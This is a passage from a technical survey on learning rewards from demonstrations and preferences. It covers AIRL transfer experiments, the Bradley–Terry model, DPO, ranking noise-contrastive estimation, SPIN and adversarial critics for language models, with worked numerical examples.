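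Their result assumes exact knowledge of the expert's policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works with finite demonstrations instead. It gives conditions under which a reward learned from two experts with the same reward and sufficiently different dynamics transfers to any dynamics, while a reward learned from one expert transfers only when the dynamics change slightly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to choose the dynamics in which to collect demonstrations. This approach suits simulators and laboratory robots better than historical records, where the environments are already fixed.

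### Transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL's split between reward and shaping by learning a reward in one environment and training a new policy on it in another. Their simplest tasks had 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transitions, with a reward of 1 for acting in one particular state. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant. With new transitions, a policy trained on this reward performed as well as one trained on the true reward. When the learned reward could also depend on actions, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage, and a policy trained on it with new transitions performed only slightly better than random.

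The deterministic proof does not cover these tasks if their transitions were stochastic as well as randomly generated. The method could still succeed, as a count of equations suggests. An error Δ must have the same average after each of the four actions, which gives three equations per state and 48 in total, for 16 unknowns. With randomly drawn probabilities, normally only a constant will satisfy them all. Real environments have much more structure, so they may leave more ambiguity.

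In the second experiment, a point mass had to reach a goal in a small maze. The way round the wall was on the left during training and on the right during testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that depended on actions encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked.

The third test used the ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Fu and colleagues learned a reward for running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of the ant's front legs. The table shows average scores over five runs.

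| What the test reused | Score with disabled legs |
|---|---|
| True reward | 316 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −43 |
| GAN-GCL, state–action reward | −45 |
| GAIL's policy, without retraining | −59 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl on its two hind legs. This is clear evidence that the reward described moving forwards rather than the original gait, although the score was only about two fifths of what the true reward achieved. The comparisons with GAIL and GAN-GCL are less informative than they look, because GAIL's final classifier is constant, so the test reused its policy, which could not adapt to the missing legs, and GAN-GCL already performed poorly on the ant before the change.

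#### Is poor transfer the fault of the training algorithm?

Several later studies found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to the reinforcement learning algorithms used with AIRL. In their theoretical argument, they replace the linked-states condition with a condition on P, the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy. They argue that, as γ approaches 1, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when P − I has rank |S| − 1, where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states.

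They then model an unknown P as a random matrix whose rows are drawn uniformly from all possible probability distributions. One singular value of P − I is zero, and the others approach 1 as the number of states grows, so the rank condition almost certainly holds. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states are consistent with this.

The rank condition is too weak, however. In the example with the gamble between A and B, P − I has rank 3, as the condition requires for four states, yet behaviour does not identify the reward. The proof averages over the expert's actions, which discards the differences between actions that identification depends on. P could meet the condition even if actions had no effect and behaviour therefore carried no information about the reward. The random-matrix model also describes mazes poorly, because an agent in a maze can move only to nearby positions. Zhang and colleagues'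 analysis allows for only a limited number of impossible moves.

The rank argument doesn't establish that the reward is identifiable, but the experiments are more useful. They compare proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from the current policy's own experience, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which also reuses older experience. The tests used five seeds for each of three maze transfers and two ant transfers, one with the disabled legs and one with legs twice as long. Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC performed almost as well as training on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. So on these tasks, the choice of algorithm can determine whether a transfer succeeds.

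#### Ships in the Arctic

Real demonstrations are a harder test because nobody knows the true reward. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells with deterministic moves between neighbours. Then they froze each learned reward and trained a policy on it from scratch.

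The main AIRL model in the study uses the classifier's logit as its reward, without the split into g and h. New policies trained on this reward reached their destinations on 59.1% of test voyages, compared with 61.7% for policies trained on GAIL's classifier. Policies trained on the state-only g from standard AIRL did best. This result supports using the split, but the dynamics stayed the same in the test, so it doesn't show whether g removes the effects of shaping.

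Other measures ranked the methods differently. AIRL predicted ships' individual moves much better than a maximum-entropy model with a linear reward, but this did not make its reward safe to optimise over a whole voyage. Complete routes generated from AIRL's reward were at least twelve times too long. An unwanted positive constant in the reward could cause such detours, since each voyage ends on arrival and a longer route would collect the constant more often. The linear model's routes were 0.77 times the correct length and stayed much closer to the real ones, but that model did worst when used to train new policies.

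### Experts who are not soft-optimal

Even with linked states and unlimited data, the learned reward is right only if the expert is soft-optimal, and people often aren't. Skalse and Abate point to evidence that people are sensitive to risk and discount the future hyperbolically, meaning they are especially impatient about short delays. The usual models of behaviour leave out both traits.

If the expert chooses more consistently than the model assumes, the learned rewards are all too large by the same factor, but the ranking of policies by expected reward stays the same. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses this for the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the expert chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the ordinary action value, computed without an entropy bonus, and β measures consistency. For this model, a wrong β is the only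 error under which the learned reward is still guaranteed to rank all policies correctly. If the model instead assumes perfectly optimal behaviour, essentially any error can make the ranking wrong.

The Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models look similar but can give substantially different predictions. Suppose a left turn leads to a viewpoint worth 1, and a right turn leads to a car park with ten identical spaces worth 0 each. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational driver compares 1 with 0 and turns left 73% of the time. A soft-optimal driver values the ten spaces together at log 10 ≈ 2.3 and turns left only 21% of the time.

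If the real driver is Boltzmann-rational, maximum-entropy learning fits the 73% by valuing the viewpoint 3.3 more than a parking space, when the correct difference is 1. The model fits the driver's behaviour perfectly, so the likelihood and discriminator gradients are both zero, and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. The error appears only when the environment changes. If nine of the ten spaces close, the driver will still turn left on 73% of days, but the learned reward predicts 96%.

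In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward. The logarithm in the soft advantage is one source of this sensitivity. If an expert who should almost never take some action takes it by accident once in a hundred times, their behaviour changes by only one percentage point, but the inferred reward can change by several units. These are worst-case results, and a particular mistake about the expert may do little damage. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which the error in the reward was large but shrank as the model of the expert improved.

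Learning the model of behaviour from data brings back the ambiguity problem in a worse form. For example, the record of a lost chess game fits both a weak player who wanted to win and a strong player who wanted to lose. Skalse and Abate describe an attempt to learn the behavioural model and the reward in two separate stages, which ran into serious practical difficulties. They also cite proofs that learning both at once from a single record, with a preference for simple explanations, always allows degenerate solutions.

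## What carries over to learning rewards from preferences?

Demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous, and good ones can be hard to obtain. Someone who can't steer a robot arm or write a good summary can often still tell which of two attempts is better. Preference learning fits a reward model to these judgements. It uses the same exponential formula as maximum-entropy learning, but the partition function cancels exactly, so it doesn't need to be estimated by importance sampling.

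### Demonstrations and comparisons as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human feedback as a choice from a set of options C. The probability of choosing option c is

P(c | C) = exp(βr(c)) / Σ_{c′ in C} exp(βr(c′))

where β again measures how consistently the person picks high rewards. Setting it to 1 fixes the scale of the rewards.

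For a demonstration, C contains every possible trajectory. The formula is then the maximum-entropy model, with Z_θ as the denominator. For a comparison, C contains only the two trajectories on offer:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp(r(τ₁)) / (exp(r(τ₁)) + exp(r(τ₂))) = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂))

where σ is the sigmoid function. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Its uses, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, range from sports analytics to psychometrics.

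At θ = 0.35, the commuter's model gives the motorway 57% of drives and the back streets 14%, a ratio of four to one. If the main road closed, that ratio would stay the same and the motorway would get 80%. So both likelihoods describe the same person, as long as removing an option doesn't change the ratio between the others.

The set of options is implicit in a demonstration, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a researcher may get it wrong. If the commuter has never heard of a faster route, the maximum-entropy model will assign that route a low reward, as if the commuter disliked it. In a comparison, the person sees both options, but one comparison usually rules out fewer rewards than one demonstration. If both trajectories reach the goal, for example, the researcher can't tell from the answer whether the goal matters.

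### Classification without a sampler

Let τ₊ be the preferred trajectory in a pair and τ₋ the rejected one. Maximum likelihood minimises the average of

−log σ(r_θ(τ₊) − r_θ(τ₋))

The preference loss is logistic, so preference learning is already classification. The loss models the person's choice given the pair, however the pair was selected. Training the reward model therefore needs neither the sampler's density nor a policy that adapts to the reward as it is learned.

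For one comparison, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

σ(r_θ(τ₋) − r_θ(τ₊)) · (∇r_θ(τ₊) − ∇r_θ(τ₋))

The first factor is the probability that the model gave to the wrong answer, so pairs that the model already ranks confidently and correctly have little effect. Averaging over many comparisons gives

Σ n_ij (P_ij − σ(r_i − r_j)) (∇r_i − ∇r_j)

where the sum runs over pairs, n_ij is the share of comparisons between i and j, and P_ij is how often people prefer i. Like the likelihood gradient, this is an observed frequency minus a predicted one, but here the choice of pairs sets the weights.

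In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove the corresponding result for the loss. Up to constants, the loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from people's preference probabilities to the model's, weighted by how often each pair occurs. If the model can match all of these probabilities, the weights don't affect the best fit. Otherwise, matching common pairs counts for more than matching rare ones.

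In the earlier model, which gives trajectory A reward θ and trajectories B and C reward zero, the fitted θ depends on which pairs people compare. Suppose the true rewards are log 0.6, log 0.3 and log 0.1, so that people prefer A to B 67% of the time and A to C 86% of the time. If they compare only A with B, the fitted θ is log 2, or 0.69. If they compare only A with C, it is log 6, or 1.79. Equal numbers of both comparisons give 1.16. The choice of pairs affects θ much as a poor sampler affects the adversarial estimate, which it could push across the same range.

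### A demonstration paired with a policy sample

Pairing each demonstration with a policy sample and labelling the demonstration as better produces preference data without asking anyone to compare them. We can train a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, but it learns something other than the expert's reward.

Suppose a pair contains τ₁ and τ₂, the demonstration comes from p and the policy sample comes independently from q. Either τ₁ is the demonstration, with probability proportional to p(τ₁)q(τ₂), or τ₂ is, with probability proportional to p(τ₂)q(τ₁). By Bayes' rule, the probability that τ₁ has the winning label is

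p(τ₁)q(τ₂) / (p(τ₁)q(τ₂) + p(τ₂)q(τ₁)) = σ(log(p(τ₁)/q(τ₁)) − log(p(τ₂)/q(τ₂)))

This has exactly the Bradley–Terry form. The best score is log(p/q) plus a constant, like the logit of an unrestricted classifier, rather than log p. Pukdee and colleagues prove this result, and *RLVF* (2024) derives it for pairs in which one known policy writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones.

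| Trajectory | Demonstrations p | Sampler q | log p | log(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.51 | 1.79 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.20 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | −2.30 | −2.08 |

The gap between A and C is 3.87 instead of 1.79 because C scores lower for being common in the policy's output as well as for being rare in the demonstrations. Once q = p, all the scores are equal, and a soft-optimal policy trained on them would choose all three trajectories equally often.

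Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse. For any preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, some pair of independent sources would produce the same preference probabilities. So even when a score fits the comparisons well, the comparisons alone can't show whether it describes what people prefer or which source an example came from.

The problem is the labels, not the two trajectories' different sources. If a person judges whether a demonstration or a policy sample is better, the label again depends on the person, and the ordinary loss is correct. The derivation also assumes that the two trajectories are independent. Pukdee and colleagues note that editing a rejected response to produce the preferred one violates this assumption, and the resulting data may not fit the Bradley–Terry model.

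### Ranking noise-contrastive estimation

Subtracting log q from each score inside the comparison repairs the loss:

−log σ([r_θ(τ) − log q(τ)] − [r_θ(τ′) − log q(τ′)])

with τ from the demonstrations and τ′ from the policy. At the optimum, r_θ − log q equals log(p/q) plus a constant, so r_θ equals log p plus a constant, whatever the sampler is. This is ranking noise-contrastive estimation with one noise sample.

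With J policy samples τ₁, …, τ_J and a demonstration τ₀, the loss is −log(w₀ / Σ_j w_j), where w_j = exp(r_θ(τ_j)) / q(τ_j) and the sum includes τ₀. The proof by Olmin and colleagues that this is a form of maximum likelihood takes only a few lines. Define

Ẑ = (1/(J + 1)) Σ_j w_j

Including the demonstration in the estimate of Z_θ makes this conditional importance sampling. Expanding the logarithm turns the loss into

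−r_θ(τ₀) + log Ẑ + log q(τ₀) + log(J + 1)

The last two terms don't depend on θ. The other terms are the negative log-likelihood of the demonstration, with Ẑ in place of Z_θ. This identity holds for every batch, whereas the surrogate identity for the adversarial classifier needed a separately fitted normaliser to be at its optimum.

If q = p_θ, all the weights are equal, and the expected gradient is J/(J + 1) times the likelihood gradient, or half of it with one policy sample per demonstration. With any other sampler, the two gradients can disagree. In the three-trajectory example with all rewards at zero and the sampler that favours C, the expected gradient with one noise sample is (0.059, 0.003, −0.062). Like the adversarial classifier's gradient, it raises B's reward slightly, although maximum likelihood would lower it.

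Including the demonstration greatly stabilises training. Olmin and colleagues compared the two kinds of importance sampling on several datasets, using 20 samples per data point and a sampler trained alongside the model. On a dataset with eight variables, the average test log-likelihood was −2,037 with ordinary importance sampling and 2.6 with the ranking loss. On the two largest datasets, ordinary importance sampling was too unstable to report results.

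The ranking loss also suits language models, where every prompt has its own partition function. Suppose one prompt has two good answers and another has twenty, all with equal rewards. Their partition functions differ by a factor of about ten, so a binary classifier with a single bias can't fit both. The ranking loss compares answers to the same prompt, so the partition function cancels. Ma and Collins (2018) prove in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* that the ranking loss recovers the correct conditional distribution for any number of noise samples, provided the model can represent it. The binary loss also needs a score flexible enough to absorb the logarithm of each prompt's partition function. When these conditions hold, both losses approach the precision of maximum likelihood as the number of noise samples grows.

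### Direct preference optimisation

Language-model developers usually want a policy, and the reward is a means to it. The standard approach fits a Bradley–Terry reward and then trains the policy to maximise

E_π[r(x, τ)] − λ KL(π‖π_ref)

where x is the prompt, π_ref is a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training, and λ sets the cost of moving away from it. The optimal policy is

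π*(τ|x) = π_ref(τ|x) exp(r(x, τ)/λ) / Z(x)

With λ = 1 and a uniform reference, this is the maximum-entropy model. Z(x) is as hard to compute as Z_θ.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid computing it by solving for the reward:

r(x, τ) = λ log(π*(τ|x) / π_ref(τ|x)) + λ log Z(x)

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels from their reward difference. Replacing π* with a trainable policy π_θ gives the loss

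−log σ(λ log(π_θ(τ₊|x)/π_ref(τ₊|x)) − λ log(π_θ(τ₋|x)/π_ref(τ₋|x)))

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises this loss on a fixed set of comparisons. The policy also serves as the reward model, so training needs no separate reward network or reinforcement learning. In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat the standard approach on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

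DPO subtracts log π_ref because the policy's objective penalises departures from the reference, so it would subtract the same term even if the responses were sampled from a different distribution. Ranking noise-contrastive estimation subtracts a similar-looking term, log q, to correct for the distribution that the negative examples were sampled from.

The two losses coincide in one case, when each preferred response is a demonstration, each rejected response is a sample from π_ref, and λ = 1. The DPO loss is then ranking noise-contrastive estimation with π_θ as the model, and its optimum is π_θ = p. Here log(p/q) is the right score because the policy starts from q, and adding log(p/q) to log q gives log p. *RLVF* confirmed this numerically with 100 possible actions and 100 million pairs. The fitted reward matched the log-ratio, and with λ = 1 the optimal policy was the one that had produced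 the preferred examples.

With a smaller λ, the optimum overshoots p, because it is proportional to q(p/q)^(1/λ). *RLVF* used λ = 0.1 for language models. At that value, the optimal policy in the three-trajectory example would choose A 99.9% of the time, although A makes up only 60% of the demonstrations. The overshoot can't be detected from the direction of the first gradient step. While π_θ still equals π_ref, the expected DPO gradient on such pairs is λ/2 times the likelihood gradient, so λ changes only the step's size.

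#### A policy that cannot represent the reward

Rafailov and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible policy can represent any reward up to a constant for each prompt. Real policies are less flexible, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO can therefore reverse preferences and lower the expected reward, even with unlimited Bradley–Terry data and exact optimisation.

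Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 0 and 1, the reference policy is uniform, and λ = 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, which adds θ to A's log-probability and 2θ to B's, both relative to C's. The policy can't favour A over C without favouring B, the worst response, even more.

| Share of comparisons | Fitted θ | Probability of B | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 33% | 1.00 |
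| A–C 90%, A–B 5%, B–C 5% | 0.60 | 54% | 0.76 |
| One third each | −0.43 | 21% | 1.11 |

People's preferences are the same in both training runs. A separate reward model that can score each response independently would recover the true rewards from either mix, and reinforcement learning could then find the best policy within the class. DPO uses the policy itself as the reward model, so the policy's limits distort the fitted reward.

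### What do comparisons identify?

If people follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model is flexible enough, comparisons determine the rewards for responses to the same prompt up to an additive constant, provided that a chain of comparisons connects the responses. Rafailov and colleagues show that this constant, which can differ between prompts, doesn't affect the optimal policy. It does affect uses that compare scores across prompts, such as discarding every response that scores below zero. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for such ambiguity, which is harmless for a given use if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result.

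In sequential tasks with random dynamics, comparisons can identify parts of the reward that demonstrations can't. Skalse and Abate show that a soft-optimal policy stays the same when the rewards of individual outcomes change but each action's average reward doesn't. The trajectory classifier therefore failed to recover the payoffs of +2 and −2 in the earlier gamble. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person comparing a winning trajectory with a losing one will prefer the win 98% of the time, and the four-unit difference can be recovered from that rate. Comparisons between long and short trajectories also reveal any constant reward per step.

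Comparisons of complete episodes from the same starting state can't reveal potential shaping, for the same reason that a trajectory classifier can't. Comparisons of short fragments could. For example, on the driver's original roads, both turns have a true reward of 0, but their shaped rewards are −0.13 and −2.13. This works only if people judge the fragment itself rather than what follows it. If someone prefers the left turn because it leads to the bridge, their preference reflects the shaped reward.

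With finite data, the choice of pairs affects how accurately reward differences can be estimated. Pukdee and colleagues identify two factors, margin and connectivity. The margin is the size of the reward difference within a pair, and a larger margin makes it easier to learn which response has the higher reward. Connectivity measures how tightly the compared pairs constrain the reward differences that matter at test time. In simulations, rejected responses that were much too easy or much too hard to tell from preferred ones led to low connectivity and poor accuracy.

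They also trained linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested all the models on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

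SHP beats the first two despite its smaller margin, which fits the theory. But four datasets is a small sample, and UltraFeedback has an advantage because it is tested on its own kind of data. Another reward model labelled the test pairs, so accuracy here means agreement with that model rather than with people.

### When people do not choose as the model assumes

The Bradley–Terry model requires the odds to multiply. If people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. Real preferences can break this rule even when they give a consistent ranking. Suppose people prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 51% of the time, and B to C 99% of the time. They prefer A to both alternatives more often than not, but with equal numbers of each comparison the fitted rewards are 0.78 for A, 1.47 for B and 0 for C. The model ranks B first because B beats C so heavily, and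 it predicts that people prefer A to B only 33% of the time.

Changing how often each pair is compared can correct this ranking, but collecting more data in the same proportions would not. If more than about 92% of the comparisons were between A and B, with the rest split evenly, A would come first. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO solution is independent of how pairs are sampled if and only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The paper's policy has a free parameter for every response, so this dependence on sampling is separate from the dependence that a limited policy causes.

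DPO and the two-stage method still agree in this situation if the policy is flexible enough and both use the same pairs. The partition function cancels by algebra, whatever people's preferences are. Both methods then fit the same closest Bradley–Terry model and can rank B first.

Changing the loss does not remove the problem. Chen and colleagues mainly study identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO that does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. With a uniform reference, it ranks responses by their average win rate against the sampled alternatives. They prove that for some consistent preferences, the choice of sampling distribution can put the best response in any position except last. The ranking is correct under any sampling distribution if preferences also get no weaker as responses get further apart in the order, a condition the example above violates.

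Misjudging how noisy people are causes a milder error. Suppose people follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards log 0.6, log 0.3 and log 0.1 for A, B and C, except that they answer at random on 20% of comparisons. The order of the fitted rewards is still correct, but the gap between A and C shrinks from 1.79 to 1.30 if people compare those two directly, or to 1.39 if they compare each only with B. A policy trained on these rewards would move too little from its reference. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) proposes methods that learn a policy without assuming a known relation between reward differences and choice probabilities, and proves that they converge.

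Sampling from the current policy brings back the feedback loop that preference learning had avoided. Developers often collect new comparisons on the latest model's responses and use that model as the next reference. Chen and colleagues prove that this process can oscillate forever when preferences are cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. When preferences have a clear order, the policy can instead collapse onto a few responses. Both failures occur when updates are aggressive and most samples come from the current policy. The paper also gives settings that guarantee convergence.

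## How is the idea used to train language models from demonstrations?

Comparisons take time and money to collect, but many tasks already have good responses that can serve as demonstrations, such as highly rated forum answers, published poems or the output of a stronger model. A classifier that contains log q suits language models because they can compute the probability of a response. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) treats text generation as a deterministic process in which each action appends one token to the text so far. A trajectory classifier therefore can't miss part of the reward because of randomness in the transitions, as it did in the gamble.

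Models that reason before they answer are a partial exception. If z is the reasoning and a the answer, the probability of the answer to a prompt x is

π(a|x) = Σ_z π(z, a|x)

which sums over every possible chain of reasoning. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, study this case, where the demonstrations contain only answers and nobody can compute their probabilities exactly.

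### Why not simply maximise likelihood?

Maximum-entropy learning needed a sampler because Z_θ was too hard to compute. An ordinary language model doesn't have this problem, because its token probabilities already sum to one. Supervised fine-tuning raises the average log-probability of the demonstrations directly. In maximum-entropy notation, it sets r_θ = log π_θ, so Z_θ = 1 for every prompt.

Swamy and colleagues give two reasons to expect that learning a reward model first won't produce a better policy than maximising likelihood directly. First, sampling from the policy can't create new information about what people want. Second, if the reward model can represent the functions log π for policies π in the chosen class, and no others, then fitting a reward and finding its soft-optimal policy gives the same policy as maximising likelihood. They prove this equivalence for preference data,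 assuming exact optimisation, and note that a similar argument applies to demonstrations.

Swamy and colleagues nevertheless got better results in their experiments by fitting a reward model first. They started two training runs from the same language model, with the same human comparisons of summaries and the same loss, that of direct preference optimisation (DPO). The first run trained directly on the comparisons. In the second, a reward model fitted to the comparisons ranked 25 new summaries per prompt, and the policy trained on the best and worst of them. The second run's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with less data.

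Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. If a simple reward model can fit the data, training only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple rewards, a much smaller set than all policies. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. If the explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear when judging is as hard as writing. It shrank to about one point with two-word summaries, and vanished with a reward that measured word overlap with a reference summary, which a judge would have to memorise. These tests all use summarisation, so other tasks may behave differently.

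A second argument for adversarial training concerns policies that can't match the demonstrations. Maximizing likelihood makes such a policy spread its probability to cover everything demonstrated. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, reproduce this with ten possible outputs, a teacher whose distribution has several peaks, and a student limited to one peak. Supervised training spread the student over all ten outputs, while adversarial training concentrated it on outputs that the teacher often produces. The adversarially trained student's outputs are therefore less varied, which matters more for poems than for arithmetic.

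Cai and colleagues add that supervised fine-tuning never exposes a model to its own mistakes, so the model isn't trained to recover from them. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because a model that can only append tokens can't undo an error. Their objection is weaker for reasoning models, which can identify a wrong step and try another.

### A classifier that needs no densities

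With a penalty weight λ on departures from a reference policy π_ref, the optimal policy is π_ref exp(r_θ/λ) / Z_θ(x), as in the derivation of DPO. Taking this as the model p_θ of the demonstrations gives the usual likelihood gradient, multiplied by 1/λ. Now let the reference policy supply the classifier's negative examples, so q = π_ref. With a fitted normaliser Ẑ(x) for each prompt, the logit is

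log π_ref + r_θ/λ − log Ẑ(x) − log π_ref = r_θ/λ − log Ẑ(x)

The two densities cancel, so an ordinary classifier that takes a prompt and a response as input, and contains no policy density, learns r_θ/λ up to a constant for each prompt. A flexible network can fit log Ẑ(x) because the prompt is one of its inputs. If r_θ starts at zero, the model starts equal to the sampler, and the first discriminator gradient is half the likelihood gradient.

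As in DPO, log(p/π_ref) is the right reward here, because the penalty makes the policy start from π_ref. The cancellation stops once an updated policy π supplies the negatives. The correct logit is then

r_θ/λ − log Ẑ(x) + log π_ref(τ|x) − log π(τ|x)

A plain classifier omits the last two densities and learns log(p/π), which changes what the policy converges to. Suppose the policy maximises the average logit minus η KL(π‖π_ref). If a perfect classifier is fitted once to the reference policy and then frozen, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref (p/π_ref)^(1/η). If the classifier is refitted after every small policy step, training can settle only where log(p/π) − η log(π/π_ref) is the same for every response, which makes π proportional to (p π_ref^η)^(1/(1+η)).

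The table gives both results for three responses, A, B and C, with demonstrations p = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and reference policy (0.10, 0.10, 0.80).

| Penalty weight η | Frozen classifier | Refitted classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.35, 0.25, 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.999, 0.001, 0.000 | 0.57, 0.30, 0.13 |
| 0.001 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |

Training against a frozen classifier reproduces the demonstrations only when the penalty weight is exactly 1, and smaller weights cause the same overshoot as in DPO. A refitted classifier works best with a small weight, because a larger penalty keeps pulling the policy back towards the reference.

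### Self-play fine-tuning

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, a method that puts the density ratio inside the classifier. At the start of each round t, the current model π_t generates a response τ′ to each prompt in the demonstration set. SPIN then trains a copy of π_t to minimise the DPO loss, with the demonstration as the preferred response, τ′ as the rejected response and π_t as the reference. The trained copy generates the rejected responses for the next round.

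Like self-contrastive estimation, SPIN generates negatives from a copy of the model, which it refreshes at the start of each round. The first gradient of each round is therefore λ/2 times the supervised fine-tuning gradient. After the first step the two gradients differ, because the negatives still come from the old model. The loss also gives less weight to pairs that the new model already separates well.

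Swamy and colleagues prove a stronger match for a linear loss, which drops the logistic function. If the current model generates new negatives before every step, the expected gradient equals the supervised one throughout training, so the negatives only add noise. If the negatives stay fixed for a whole round, a linear loss can fall without limit as the model makes them less and less probable. Chen, Deng and colleagues chose the logistic loss for this reason.

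They also prove that a fully optimised round, with a flexible enough model, gives

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t (p/π_t)^(1/λ)

and that training can stop only at p if λ is suitably chosen. It may not get there. Up to a constant, each complete round multiplies the error log(π_t/p) by 1 − 1/λ. With λ = 1, one round removes the error. With λ = 2, each round halves it. At λ = 1/2 the error changes sign for ever, and at 0.1 it grows ninefold each round. Chen, Deng and colleagues recommend raising λ as the model approaches the demonstrations, and they stop each round after two passes through the data, which limits the overshoot.

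Their experiments started from a seven-billion-parameter model that had been supervised fine-tuned on 200,000 dialogues, and SPIN used 50,000 prompts from the same set. Over four rounds, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, with 2.66 points of the gain coming in the first round. Further supervised training added less than one point. By the second round, SPIN also beat a model trained by DPO on 62,000 additional comparisons. The first gradient step is the same for SPIN and supervised training, so SPIN's larger gain must come from later in training. Possible causes include the fixed negatives and the overshoot, but the experiments don't separate them.

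Cai and colleagues tested a method closely related to SPIN, using three rounds of DPO with λ = 0.1. An AI judge scored a 1.5-billion-parameter model's poems at 53.7 after supervised fine-tuning, then at 48.6, 10.3 and 29.3 in successive rounds. The score of a model twice as large rose from 57.4 to 69.8. Overshooting could explain the smaller model's erratic scores, though one pass through the data per round is unlikely to reach the theoretical optimum.

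### What do separate critics optimise?

Most recent systems train a separate classifier, or critic, that does not use the policy's density. *GLARE*, for example, trains its critic to rank a reference continuation of a meeting above continuations from the current policy. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) traces such methods back to recurrent networks and small pretrained models. Without the density, the critic's objective depends on its loss and its inputs.

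In generative adversarial distillation (GAD), Chi and colleagues train a student model on text from a proprietary teacher whose probabilities are unavailable. A critic scores each response and is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss to score the teacher's response above the student's. Its optimal score is therefore log(p/π) plus a constant for each prompt, where p and π are the probabilities of the response under the teacher and the student. The constant does not affect the student, because training compares each score with the average for eight responses to the same prompt. With a perfect critic, the student's update reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence from student to teacher, apart from a rescaling of the scores for each prompt.

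Cai and colleagues start from the KL-regularised likelihood gradient above but replace the optimal policy with the current one, so their update is a likelihood gradient only if the current policy is already optimal for the current reward. Their method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), uses a language model as the critic. In the basic version, the reward is the critic's probability that an answer came from the expert, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to identify the source correctly. For a fixed policy, this training maximises E_p[r] − E_π[r] with r between 0 and 1. The best critic gives 1 to every answer that is more common in the demonstrations than in the policy's output and 0 to the rest, and the maximum is the total variation distance, half the sum of |p − π| over all answers. In the example, A and B would both get 1, although A is six times as common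 in the demonstrations as in the policy's output and B only three times.

The final version of RARO moves further from likelihood. The critic compares the expert's answer with the policy's, reasons about them, and either tries to pick out the expert's or declares a tie. On the mathematics tasks, it earns 1 for identifying the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie, so it should declare a tie whenever its chance of picking correctly is below 55%. The reward for an answer now depends on the other answer in the pair, and the derivation doesn't cover rewards of this kind.

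Wiliński and colleagues use a critic that receives only eight features of a response, and they work out which differences it can detect. The critic's best output is 1/2 everywhere exactly when the demonstrations and the policy's responses have the same averages for the features, their squares and their pairwise products. The policy may differ from the demonstrations in any other way. This is close to moment matching in economics, with a person choosing the features.

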